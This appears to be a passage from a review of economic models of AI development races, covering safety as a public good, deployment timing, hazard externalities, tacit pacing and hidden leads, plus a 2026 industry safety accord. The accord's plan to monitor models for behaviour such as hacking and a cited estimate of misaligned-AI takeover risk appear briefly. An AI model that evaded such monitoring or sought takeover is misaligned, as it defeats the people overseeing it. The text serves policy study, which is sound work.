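Developers with different stakes still invest too little in security. If one would lose 20 in a disaster and another would lose 10, the second stops reducing the risk at 10%, although 6.7% would be best for the two together. The first developer would gain by paying for some of the second's security.

The weakest-link rule doesn't describe every danger that one careless developer can create. If each developer's system could independently cause a catastrophe, making any one system safer would help everyone, and the problem would again be the hazard externality.

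**Best shot.** One good method for controlling advanced AI might be enough if its discoverer published it. AI Impacts (2016) put technical safety work in this category, alongside defence against asteroids, and thought that some government would probably make a substantial attempt if there were no race. In the example, a developer that does the work loses 2.3 by doing it and expects to lose another 1 from the remaining risk. This total of 3.3 is much better than the certain loss of 10 if nobody does the work, but the other developers expect to lose only 1. Each would therefore rather let someone else do it.

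Hirshleifer concluded that public goods are undersupplied most under best shot and least under weakest link. Sum and best shot give the same risk in the example because, as in Varian's model, each unit of effort costs the same, so having one developer do all the work is no more expensive than sharing it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same ranking in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, which tested all three rules in the laboratory with players who moved in turn.

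Discovering an AI safety method is a best-shot problem, but adopting it is closer to a weakest-link problem if any developer that ignores it could still cause a catastrophe. Funding research would solve only the discovery problem. AI Impacts similarly distinguishes technical work, which one country could do alone, from avoiding a race, which requires every country capable of building the technology to hold back.

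### When contributions need a threshold

Some public goods are produced only if enough people contribute. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) used a model of this kind of good to study why ethical guidelines for AI seem to have so little effect. By 2019, a survey had found 84 sets of such guidelines.

In one model, 100 researchers work in groups, and each either gives something up to follow a norm or ignores it. A group is safe if enough of its members follow the norm; otherwise, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. Researchers tend to copy others who are doing better.

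Following the norm changes the outcome only if a researcher's group would otherwise be exactly one person short. Suppose following the norm takes 10% of a researcher's resources, half the group must follow it, and members lose 50% on average if the group falls short. Following the norm is worthwhile only if the chance of being the deciding member is above 20%. If half of all researchers follow the norm, that chance is 37.5% in a group of four. In a group of 20, it is at most about 18% no matter what share of researchers follow the norm, so ignoring the norm is always better for the individual researcher.

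Ignoring random changes in behaviour, the norm dies out even in groups of four if fewer than about 8% of researchers follow it. If more do, it spreads until about 69% follow it, at which point a researcher's chance of being the deciding member has fallen back to 20%.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend modest, undemanding commitments among small, voluntary groups. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because cooperation depends on how much risk people perceive. But exaggerating is risky, because people who discover it may stop believing the warnings.

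The advice about small groups is sensible for a laboratory adopting a standard for its own research, but it doesn't apply to a global catastrophe. In the model, a group's failure harms only its own members, but dividing the world's AI researchers into smaller groups would not stop one group's disaster from reaching the rest. The model also has no prize for finishing first, so a researcher who ignores the norm saves effort without overtaking anyone.

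### Two firms deciding when to deploy

Free riding usually means doing too little safety work, but it can also make firms deploy too slowly. Choi and colleagues show how this can happen in a model with two firms and two periods.

Each firm has a new AI technology that is unsafe with probability λ. It can deploy in the first period or wait and test. Deployment reveals by the end of the period whether the technology is safe, and if it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. Testing never flags a safe technology as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β. A firm that waits privately observes its own test result. If its rival deployed, it also learns whether the rival's technology was safe. It then decides whether to deploy in the second period.

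The two technologies may also be similar, so their risks have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the technologies are always either both safe or both unsafe. If both firms deploy at the same time, they split the market equally. If one deploys first and its technology is safe, it keeps a share *k* of more than half the market when the other firm enters.

### The race to deploy first

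Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 100 per period from a safe technology and loses 100 from an unsafe one. Firms that share the market share these amounts too. Each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, testing is perfect, and a firm that deploys first keeps 90% of the market.

Deploying in the first period loses 10 on average, since 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −10. Perfect testing would provide the same information without the loss, so the firms' joint profit is highest if both wait. But a firm that deploys early gains an extra 40% of the second-period market if both technologies turn out to be safe.

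| Expected profit | Independent risks | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, both wait | 34.9 | 28.7 |
| The early firm, rival waits | 33.0 | 31.7 |
| The waiting firm, rival early | 26.8 | 15.6 |
| Each firm, both early | 29.9 | 23.7 |

With a correlation of 0.5, deploying early is better whatever the rival does, so both firms do it and each gets 23.7 instead of the 28.7 it would get if both waited. This is another prisoner's dilemma, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. They find that a larger first-mover advantage makes it more likely. Higher correlation does too, because a firm with a safe technology is then more likely to face a rival with a safe one, and the larger market share from deploying first is valuable only against a rival that survives.

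With independent risks, each firm does best to match its rival, so the game has one equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both deploy early. Both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they wait, but fear of missing out can lead them to deploy early. The expected gain from being first is 8.1, which is less than the first-period loss of 10 that a firm would bear if it deployed alone but more than the loss of 5 that it would bear if both deployed.

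This second equilibrium depends on the assumption that a firm with half the market bears only half the loss from an unsafe technology. This assumption is reasonable for faults that harm individual customers, but less so for a catastrophe that would be just as bad with half as many users. If each firm bore the full loss of 100, the only equilibrium under independent risks would have both firms wait. With a correlation of 0.5, exactly one firm would deploy early.

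### Waiting for the rival to go first

Now suppose that the technologies are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe (ρ = 1), and that testing catches only 80% of unsafe ones. The chance that they are unsafe is 60%, and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market. A firm can now learn whether its own technology is safe by watching the other firm deploy.

A firm that deploys alone loses 20 on average in the first period. It then has a 40% chance of earning 60, so it expects a total of 4. Its rival takes no risk and has a 40% chance of earning 40, so it expects 16. Each firm expects 10 if both deploy early and 9.2 if both wait.

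Waiting is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both firms wait and together expect 18.4, although they would get 20 if at least one deployed early. This too is a prisoner's dilemma, but here self-interest delays deployment. The public good is the information that deployment produces, and each firm would like its rival to provide it.

The firms could do better by sharing their test results, an option the model leaves out. If their tests miss dangers independently, both would miss an unsafe technology only 4% of the time. Each firm could then wait and expect a payoff of 18.8, about twice what it gets when the results stay private.

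A firm can have a reason to wait even if its technology is unrelated to its rival's. If the rival deploys early, there is a good chance it will withdraw and leave the firm with the whole market. Choi and colleagues call this free riding on the rival's exit.

### What happens as the risk rises

To compare levels of risk, Choi and colleagues give both periods equal weight and set the cost of an unsafe technology equal to one period's profit from a safe one. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, their conditions give four ranges of risk.

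| Chance that a technology is unsafe | Possible departure from the highest joint profit |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None, because both firms should deploy early and do |
| 50% to 62% | A race to the bottom |
| 62% to 73% | Too little early deployment |
| Above 73% | None, because both firms should wait and do |

At moderate risk, a larger market share can justify the expected loss from deploying early. At higher risk, the expected loss is too great, so each firm would rather let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. A stronger first-mover advantage extends the range of risk in which a race to the bottom is possible, up to 67%.

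In the two middle ranges, whether anything goes wrong depends on how accurate testing is and how alike the technologies are. The table also assumes the firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they don't, fear of missing out can produce a race to the bottom in the 62% to 73% range as well.

The percentages are high because deploying an unsafe technology costs a firm so little. If it cost nine times one period's profit, firms would lose money on average by deploying early whenever the risk was above 10%.

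Firms in the model choose when to deploy their technologies but can't spend more to make them safer. Choi and colleagues name safety investment as the natural next step. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further harm, so it doesn't apply when a deployment destroys both the firm responsible and the rival that would have learned from it.

The table compares timing only by the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that society is best off when both firms wait, provided the harm from an unsafe technology is large enough and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first. In the example of identical technologies, suppose a safe product is also worth 100 per period to consumers. It would then be best for society if both firms waited whenever an unsafe technology would do more than about 208 of damage in total. Above that level,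 free riding between the firms protects the public by delaying deployment, and an agreement to end it by deploying sooner would raise the firms' profits but leave the public worse off.

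## How much racing comes from the prize and how much from shared danger

Developers in a race have two reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together. Speed can win them the prize at a rival's expense, and some of the danger it creates falls on the rival. How much each reason contributes matters because the remedies differ. Sharing the winner's profits weakens only the first reason, while making a developer pay for the danger it creates weakens only the second. Gan tries to separate the two in a model of three frontier companies.

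### What goes into the model

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses only *x*, the share of its computing power that goes into capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies decide, and better models speed up research, so progress is slow at first. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in about the last three.

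A company can cause a catastrophe by running a very capable model or by training a stronger one with unknown properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of it removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. A slower company therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer at each one.

Most of the important numbers are assumptions. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how quickly safety knowledge grows.

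Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then calculates how much a head start must improve a company's chance of winning for that to be its best choice. The model takes the race's 18-month length and 75% risk as inputs rather than predicting them, and estimates how much the same companies would slow down under different rules.

### The value of a month

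Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a risk of 75% corresponds to *H* = 1.39 and a risk of 6% to about 0.06. The value of a month is the amount by which *H* falls if development takes one month longer:

*V* = *H*′(*x*) / τ(*x*)

where *H*′ is the hazard added by a small increase in research and τ is the number of months that the increase saves.

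At racing speed, *V* is 8.3%, so one more month lowers *H* by 0.083 and would reduce the 75% risk to about 73%. The extra safety knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.108, but the extra month of exposure raises it by about 0.026. *V* shrinks as the companies slow down, because they already have enough safety knowledge to remove most of the remaining danger. If nobody learned anything about safety during the delay, it would only prolong the exposure, and *V* would be negative.

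A company keeps slowing down until the value of another month of delay drops to what Gan calls its hurdle. Suppose the prize is worth 30 and each of three companies has another 10 at stake. If the companies are level, each has a one-third chance of the prize and expects 20 in total. Arriving a month before the others raises a company's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.5, or 2.5% of what it expects. At a discount rate of 3% a year, getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, so the company gains 2.75% from each month it saves.

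Its research accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so when it saves a month on its own it raises *H* by *V*/3. The company stops slowing down when *V*/3 = 2.75%, which makes its hurdle 8.25%. With *N* companies, the condition is

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, and therefore *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake (30 out of 60 in the example), and κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds in the logit contest. Gan gets κ = 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

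If a lottery decided who got the prize, speed would not help anyone win it, so κ would be zero and the hurdle would fall to *Nr*, or 0.75%. A common rule also leaves each company's chance of winning unchanged, because it moves every company's arrival date together. Whoever sets the rule in the companies' joint interest also counts the danger to all of them, which lowers the hurdle further, to *r*, or 0.25%.

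One can also keep the prize but make each company count all the danger its own research creates, which gives four cases.

| What makes companies hurry, besides impatience | Hurdle | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and hazard externality (the race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
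| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Putting only 0.06% of computing power into research would not necessarily halt it. A company whose computing power doubled every six months would have about 2,900 times as much after 69 months, and 0.06% of that is more than it owned at the start. This assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same pace for almost six years while their models improved very slowly, which seems unlikely.

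The 69 months are also best only when judged by the companies' joint profit. Customers would wait four years longer for the most capable systems, but in the meantime about 95% of computing power would serve them, compared with 45% in the race. The companies' payoffs include neither effect.

### Why the prize explains 91%, 39% or 65% of the gap

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the prize after that lowers it by another 27 points, or 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the reduction.

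The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. With a prize to win, that raises its hurdle from 2.75% to 8.25%. With no prize, the only gain left is the 0.25% from impatience, so the hurdle rises only to 0.75%. Since the effect of each cause depends on the other, the race can't be divided neatly between them.

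If policy could remove only one cause of racing, then at a 75% risk, removing the prize would do almost as well as a common rule, while removing the hazard externality would leave a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

That ranking reverses if racing is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Removing the prize closes 69% of this gap if done first and 20% if done after removing the hazard externality, for an average of 44%. Removing only the hazard externality would therefore close 80% of the gap, more than removing only the prize.

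The prize matters less in this case because of how the calibration works. When the danger is lower, a month of delay at racing speed prevents less of it, and *V* is only 1.7%. Impatience and the hazard externality already account for 0.75%, which leaves about 1% for the prize, compared with 7.5% before. The fitted κ therefore falls, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds by about 1.1 instead of 2.5, even though customers, products and market shares are the same in both cases.

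The main weakness of the decomposition is that Gan doesn't measure how much a head start is worth in the AI market. Gan instead attributes to the prize whatever part of the assumed speed the other causes can't explain, so the more dangerous racing is assumed to be, the more tempting the prize must be to explain why anyone races. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, the companies would choose at least 50% research even without competing for the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of catastrophe between 5% and 10%. Those estimates aren't about a full-speed takeoff, but a company that believed a figure in that range for its own race would need no prize to go this fast.

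The model also assumes that the companies know how dangerous speed is. If the true risk were 75% but their executives believed it was 10%, they would race because they underestimated the risk, which is a separate cause from the prize and the externality. Better evidence about the danger might then slow them down more than either remedy.

The result changes less when Gan varies the remaining inputs one at a time, with removing the prize first closing between 83% and 96% of the gap. But if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium, because the same danger is concentrated in fewer months and delay adds more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, each company would do better to either slow almost to a stop or go as fast as it can.

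### More rivals, and one company's restraint

One version of the model assumes that a newcomer brings its own computing power but adds no danger. In that version, with two companies instead of three, each puts 11% of its computing power into research, the takeoff period lasts 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five companies, each puts in 95%, the takeoff period lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%.

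The results for four and five companies are identical because a company that spends 5% on safety can spend at most 95% on research, which leaves nothing for customers. No real company could finance itself this way for more than a year, but the model allows it because the payoffs don't include revenue during the race. The 81% is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

If only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the company's own third of the danger, since the risk would fall to 61% even if its rivals didn't react.

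The rivals slow down, cutting research from 50% to 35%. The restrained company now has about a 1% chance of the prize, so each rival has one serious competitor left and an almost even chance of winning. A month's head start is then worth about 2.3% of what each expects, down from 2.5%.

A much milder rule for everyone would do more. If a common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the companies would put 7.7% of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 47%. But the companies wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to follow either rule. At the common rule's pace of 0.06%, for example, another month of delay lowers *H* by only 0.25%, while a company acting alone would accept that delay only if it lowered *H* by at least 8.3%.

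### Why safer companies race faster

Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies stayed at 50% research, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger ahead, a month of delay prevents less of it, so *V* drops below the hurdle of 8.3%. The companies then raise their research share to 61%, where *V* is back at the hurdle, and the risk ends up at 66%, which means about a quarter of the improvement is lost.

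Speeding up when the danger falls isn't reckless in itself. Under a common rule, the same improvement would raise the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the risk would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%. Racing companies give up more safety because their hurdle is much higher to begin with.

Spending more on safety research has a similar effect. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies would put the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk would be 54%, compared with 4% if they spent the same amount on safety under a common rule.

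Companies in this model can't choose what share of their computing power goes to safety research, because the payoffs would make their choices unrealistic. Serving customers earns them nothing, so a company free to choose would move the computing power it uses for customers into safety research and lose nothing by doing so. The model can therefore show only how fast companies develop AI with a given safety share, not whether competition makes them neglect safety research.

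### Publishing everything at once

In theory, the race would end if every company published its capability findings immediately. All the companies would be working from the same findings, so none could get ahead, and moving faster would no longer help any of them win the prize.

Sharing a frontier would also remove the hazard externality. When the companies work separately, a company that does more research gets all of the time saved, but its rivals share the danger. When three companies share a frontier, work that would have saved one of them a month saves each of them about a third of a month and adds a third as much danger. Each company then faces the same ratio of danger to time saved as the industry does, so its hurdle falls to *r*, as it would under a common rule.

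This looks inconsistent with Bostrom's worry that openness tightens a race, but that worry applies when a developer can still pull ahead. Sharing is usually incomplete, which makes companies more equal but still leaves them something to gain from speed. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and one that holds back its best findings has a reason to hurry again. Publication would therefore need enforcement, just as a limit on speed would. The findings would also reach foreign developers, which Gan leaves out.

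### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor assess the controls, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

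The accord is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. The reporters note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

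The accord has since gained some deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories. By 6 December the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

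Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it contains no limit on speed and no penalties. A month's head start is worth as much to each company as it was before. Audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to do more or better safety research, but companies would offset part of that gain by going faster. Turning the four layers into law, which the signatories left open, would make them binding without changing this. A common rule on research would change it, if competition law allowed one, but the rule would have to cover every company in the race. Trump described that race mainly as one between the United States and China, with no "second place".

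The conclusion about audits follows partly from the model's assumption that safety research never slows capability research. In practice an audit could delay a company, because the accord calls on signatories to fix the problems their auditors find. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new AI model over safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. If companies had to fix each AI model's problems before training the next one, the accord would limit their speed, although it doesn't mention speed. But a company that went ahead anyway would face no penalty under the accord and would gain a head start on any rival that stopped to fix problems.

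## When rivals hold back without an agreement, and what they must be able to see

A head start is worth less if the rival notices it and speeds up too. Most of the models of AI competition so far leave this out, because each developer chooses its speed or safety level once and can't respond to the others' choices. In a game played over time, a developer can slow down, watch what its rival does, and speed up again if the rival doesn't follow.

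Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. In their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they ask when firms that care only about profit would hold back without any agreement.

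### Racing against safety knowledge

In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, between zero and one, regardless of what the firms do. Disaster can't happen while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold, the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle. Above the threshold, disaster strikes at a rate λ, which may rise with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold leaves the danger in place until safety knowledge catches up.

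A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate *e*^(α*A* − β*B*). Its profit grows with its own capability at the rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the rate β. Since α is larger than β and development costs nothing, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. If both pace, advancing at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger. Pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β) but removes the danger λ. A disaster costs a firm all its future profit, so a 1% chance of disaster is as bad as losing 1% of that profit. So both firms prefer pacing together if λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

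A leader gives up more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. If the rival races regardless, the leader loses β to the rival's progress whether or not it slows down, so slowing down reduces its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. The leader gains by slowing down only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

These two cutoffs divide the model into three ranges. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table uses a constant danger and a discount rate of 3 per period, and gives values as multiples of a firm's current profit per period. The fourth column is for a leader on the threshold whose lead is too long for its rival to close.

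| Danger of racing (λ) | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

When the danger changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant danger that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the changing danger. "Pacing only" means merely that a strategy of always racing fails, because a leader would sometimes do better to slow down.

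### Why low danger forces a race

At λ = 0.3, a firm that races gets at least 0.435 whatever its rival does. It sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and a slower rival would only increase its profit. Pacing yields 0.400, so neither firm would stick to it.

Both firms are better off racing, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They would reject even a binding agreement to pace, although a danger of 0.3 means a 26% chance of disaster in each period and certain disaster if they race forever. The case for slowing down would have to rest on harm to people outside the two firms.

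Low danger alone doesn't rule out every other pattern. Fudenberg and Koh prove that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome for level firms on the threshold if the firms also discount the future heavily enough. With these values of α and β, the discount rate plus λ must exceed 5, and here the sum is only 3.3.

The cutoffs are easier to interpret as yearly rates. If slowing down together would cut each firm's profit growth by 20 percentage points a year, the firms would do so only if racing carried at least an 18% chance of disaster a year. That is an alarming risk for firms to accept, and they would accept more in a faster-growing market. However, Fudenberg and Koh have not fitted the model to AI companies.

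### How the threat of a race sustains restraint

At λ = 0.7, both firms prefer pacing, but each would race if it expected the other to. They can sustain pacing with a grim trigger strategy, in which each firm paces as long as the other has always paced and races forever after any departure. If the firms can see each other's progress immediately, a firm that speeds up sets off a race, and its payoff falls from 0.400 to 0.370.

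A threat works only if the firm would carry it out. Here it would, because a firm loses by slowing down alone once its rival is racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that for a wide range of profit functions, if the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to a permanent race. But a grim trigger never lets the firms return to pacing, so a firm that mistook a rival's ordinary product launch for a departure from pacing would start a race that neither wanted.

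For some values in the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which patient firms take turns developing above the safety threshold, each tolerating its rival's turn because its own will follow. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. Cooperation that raises the firms' joint profit can therefore put everyone else in more danger.

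### Leads, and starting too late

A leading firm's willingness to wait depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. It can pace for 0.2 periods while the follower races to catch up. If the follower then keeps racing, waiting is worth 0.340 to the leader, less than the 0.345 from racing immediately. If the follower also paces, waiting is worth 0.370.

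A longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. With a constant danger of 0.9, it waits only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a longer lead, its advantage would shrink for too long before it benefited from joint pacing. But when the danger is above 1, a leader on the threshold waits no matter how far ahead it is. In the 2013 model with public information, a longer lead let the leader be more careful. The effect differs here because a lead earns profit for as long as the leader holds it.

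Firms can also start too late to hold back. At a danger of 0.9, two evenly matched firms will pause for safety knowledge to catch up only if that takes less than about 0.12 periods. If they are further above the threshold, they race forever, because a long pause would expose them to the danger while their profits did not grow. Firms that start far enough above the threshold keep racing even in the "pacing only" range. Restraint is therefore easier to establish before capabilities run ahead of safety. The model also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, but AI developers do not know this.

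### When shared ruin drops out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose deployment costs 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 if it caused ruin. A player that deploys first expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 8, where *V* is the prize. If its rival deploys first, it expects −20. The expected loss of 20 from ruin is the same either way, so deploying first is better than letting the rival do so whenever *V* is above 10. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 35. Between 10 and 35, players deploy at an expected loss, and Tan calls this range the suicide region. If ruin meant a loss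 of 200, the lower limit would still be 10, but the upper limit would rise to 60, so a larger loss would widen the region.

At *V* = 20, the player that deploys first expects −12 and the other expects −20, but both get zero if neither deploys. A player that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too. If both tried to deploy and each had an even chance of being first, each would expect −16, which is still better than the −20 from letting the rival deploy first. The one-shot choice is therefore an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both rush. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because deploying there is by definition worse than nobody deploying. A larger catastrophe widens both the range in which mutual restraint is possible and the range in which a mutual rush is possible.

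Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each player expects its rival to accelerate even if it holds back itself, which rules out the equilibrium in which both wait. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much the result depends on this assumption. In deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first keeps the peace, so the cost of war no longer cancels out. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were above 35, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

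Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, can see a rival slow down and can respond. The two papers agree that if a rival will race no matter what, a firm level with it can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway. They disagree about whether real developers are like that. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. This is weak evidence that their companies' plans depend on what others do, because the three gave up nothing by saying so.

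Distrust makes Tan's result worse. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 75%, its threshold for deploying falls from 10 to 3.75. The size of the catastrophe now matters, and fear of a larger one makes the player more eager to deploy before a rival it considers careless.

Greater danger can also prolong a race if the danger persists after development stops. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a dangerous technology leaves a permanent risk of collapse, so a firm that stops still faces the risk it has already created. The firm therefore compares the profit from going further with only the additional risk. If the existing risk is high, the firm has little future profit to protect and goes further. In their other results, danger deters firms because they can escape it by holding back.

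### Waiting to learn

Waiting has a second benefit if developers learn to make the technology safe in the meantime. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models this choice for two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy safely and win.

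Suppose one state is at the second level and the other at the first, and each has a 25% chance of learning more in any period. Losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 22% risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait. If the laggard catches up before the leader masters the technology, they deploy the weaker version, which has a 5% risk. The race then ends in disaster about 4% of the time.

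Now suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 15%. Both states then deploy it immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 16%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation. Larger safety improvements would eventually bring the chance of disaster back down. If the states are so hostile that they would deploy the dangerous version anyway, improvements reduce that chance straight away.

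Something similar can happen in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If a safety advance lowered the danger of racing from 0.7 to 0.4, pacing would no longer last, and two firms that had faced no danger would face a 33% chance of disaster per period. An advance that increased *g*, the speed of safety research, would instead make pacing easier to sustain. At *g* = 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because pacing firms give up less progress.

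In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. The dangerous laggard is hostile and close enough that a rushed deployment might work. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. A leader might also offer a laggard something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

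### What a hidden lead is worth

The grim trigger works best when a firm can see immediately that its rival has sped up. But AI companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, rivals can't see the model, and it creates neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly starts racing runs at full speed for *L* periods before its rival finds out and starts racing too. This gives the firm a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps until a disaster occurs. With the earlier numbers and λ = 0.7, a lag of 0.4 periods gives it a lead of 0.2. Cheating is then worth 0.420, compared with 0.400 from pacing, so neither firm can rely on the other to hold back.

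| Danger of racing (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing can last, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Below 0.5, the firms would rather race no matter how short the lag is. Transparency therefore matters most in the middle range, where it determines whether firms that want to hold back can trust each other to do so. It doesn't guarantee that they will, because with any lag, a joint race remains an equilibrium however high the danger is.

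Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Even a perfect audit would have limited use if the results came out after the firm had built its lead.

### When faster news makes restraint harder

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. If each knows that the other is willing to stop, a race that never ends becomes an equilibrium only when the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. If the firms also doubt each other's willingness to stop, faster news is not always better.

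Now suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and a 92% chance that the rival will race forever whatever happens.

| Average delay before the news arrives | What two willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| 4 periods | Stop together immediately, or race forever |
| 1 period | Only race forever |
| Half a period | One can stop first and let the other follow |

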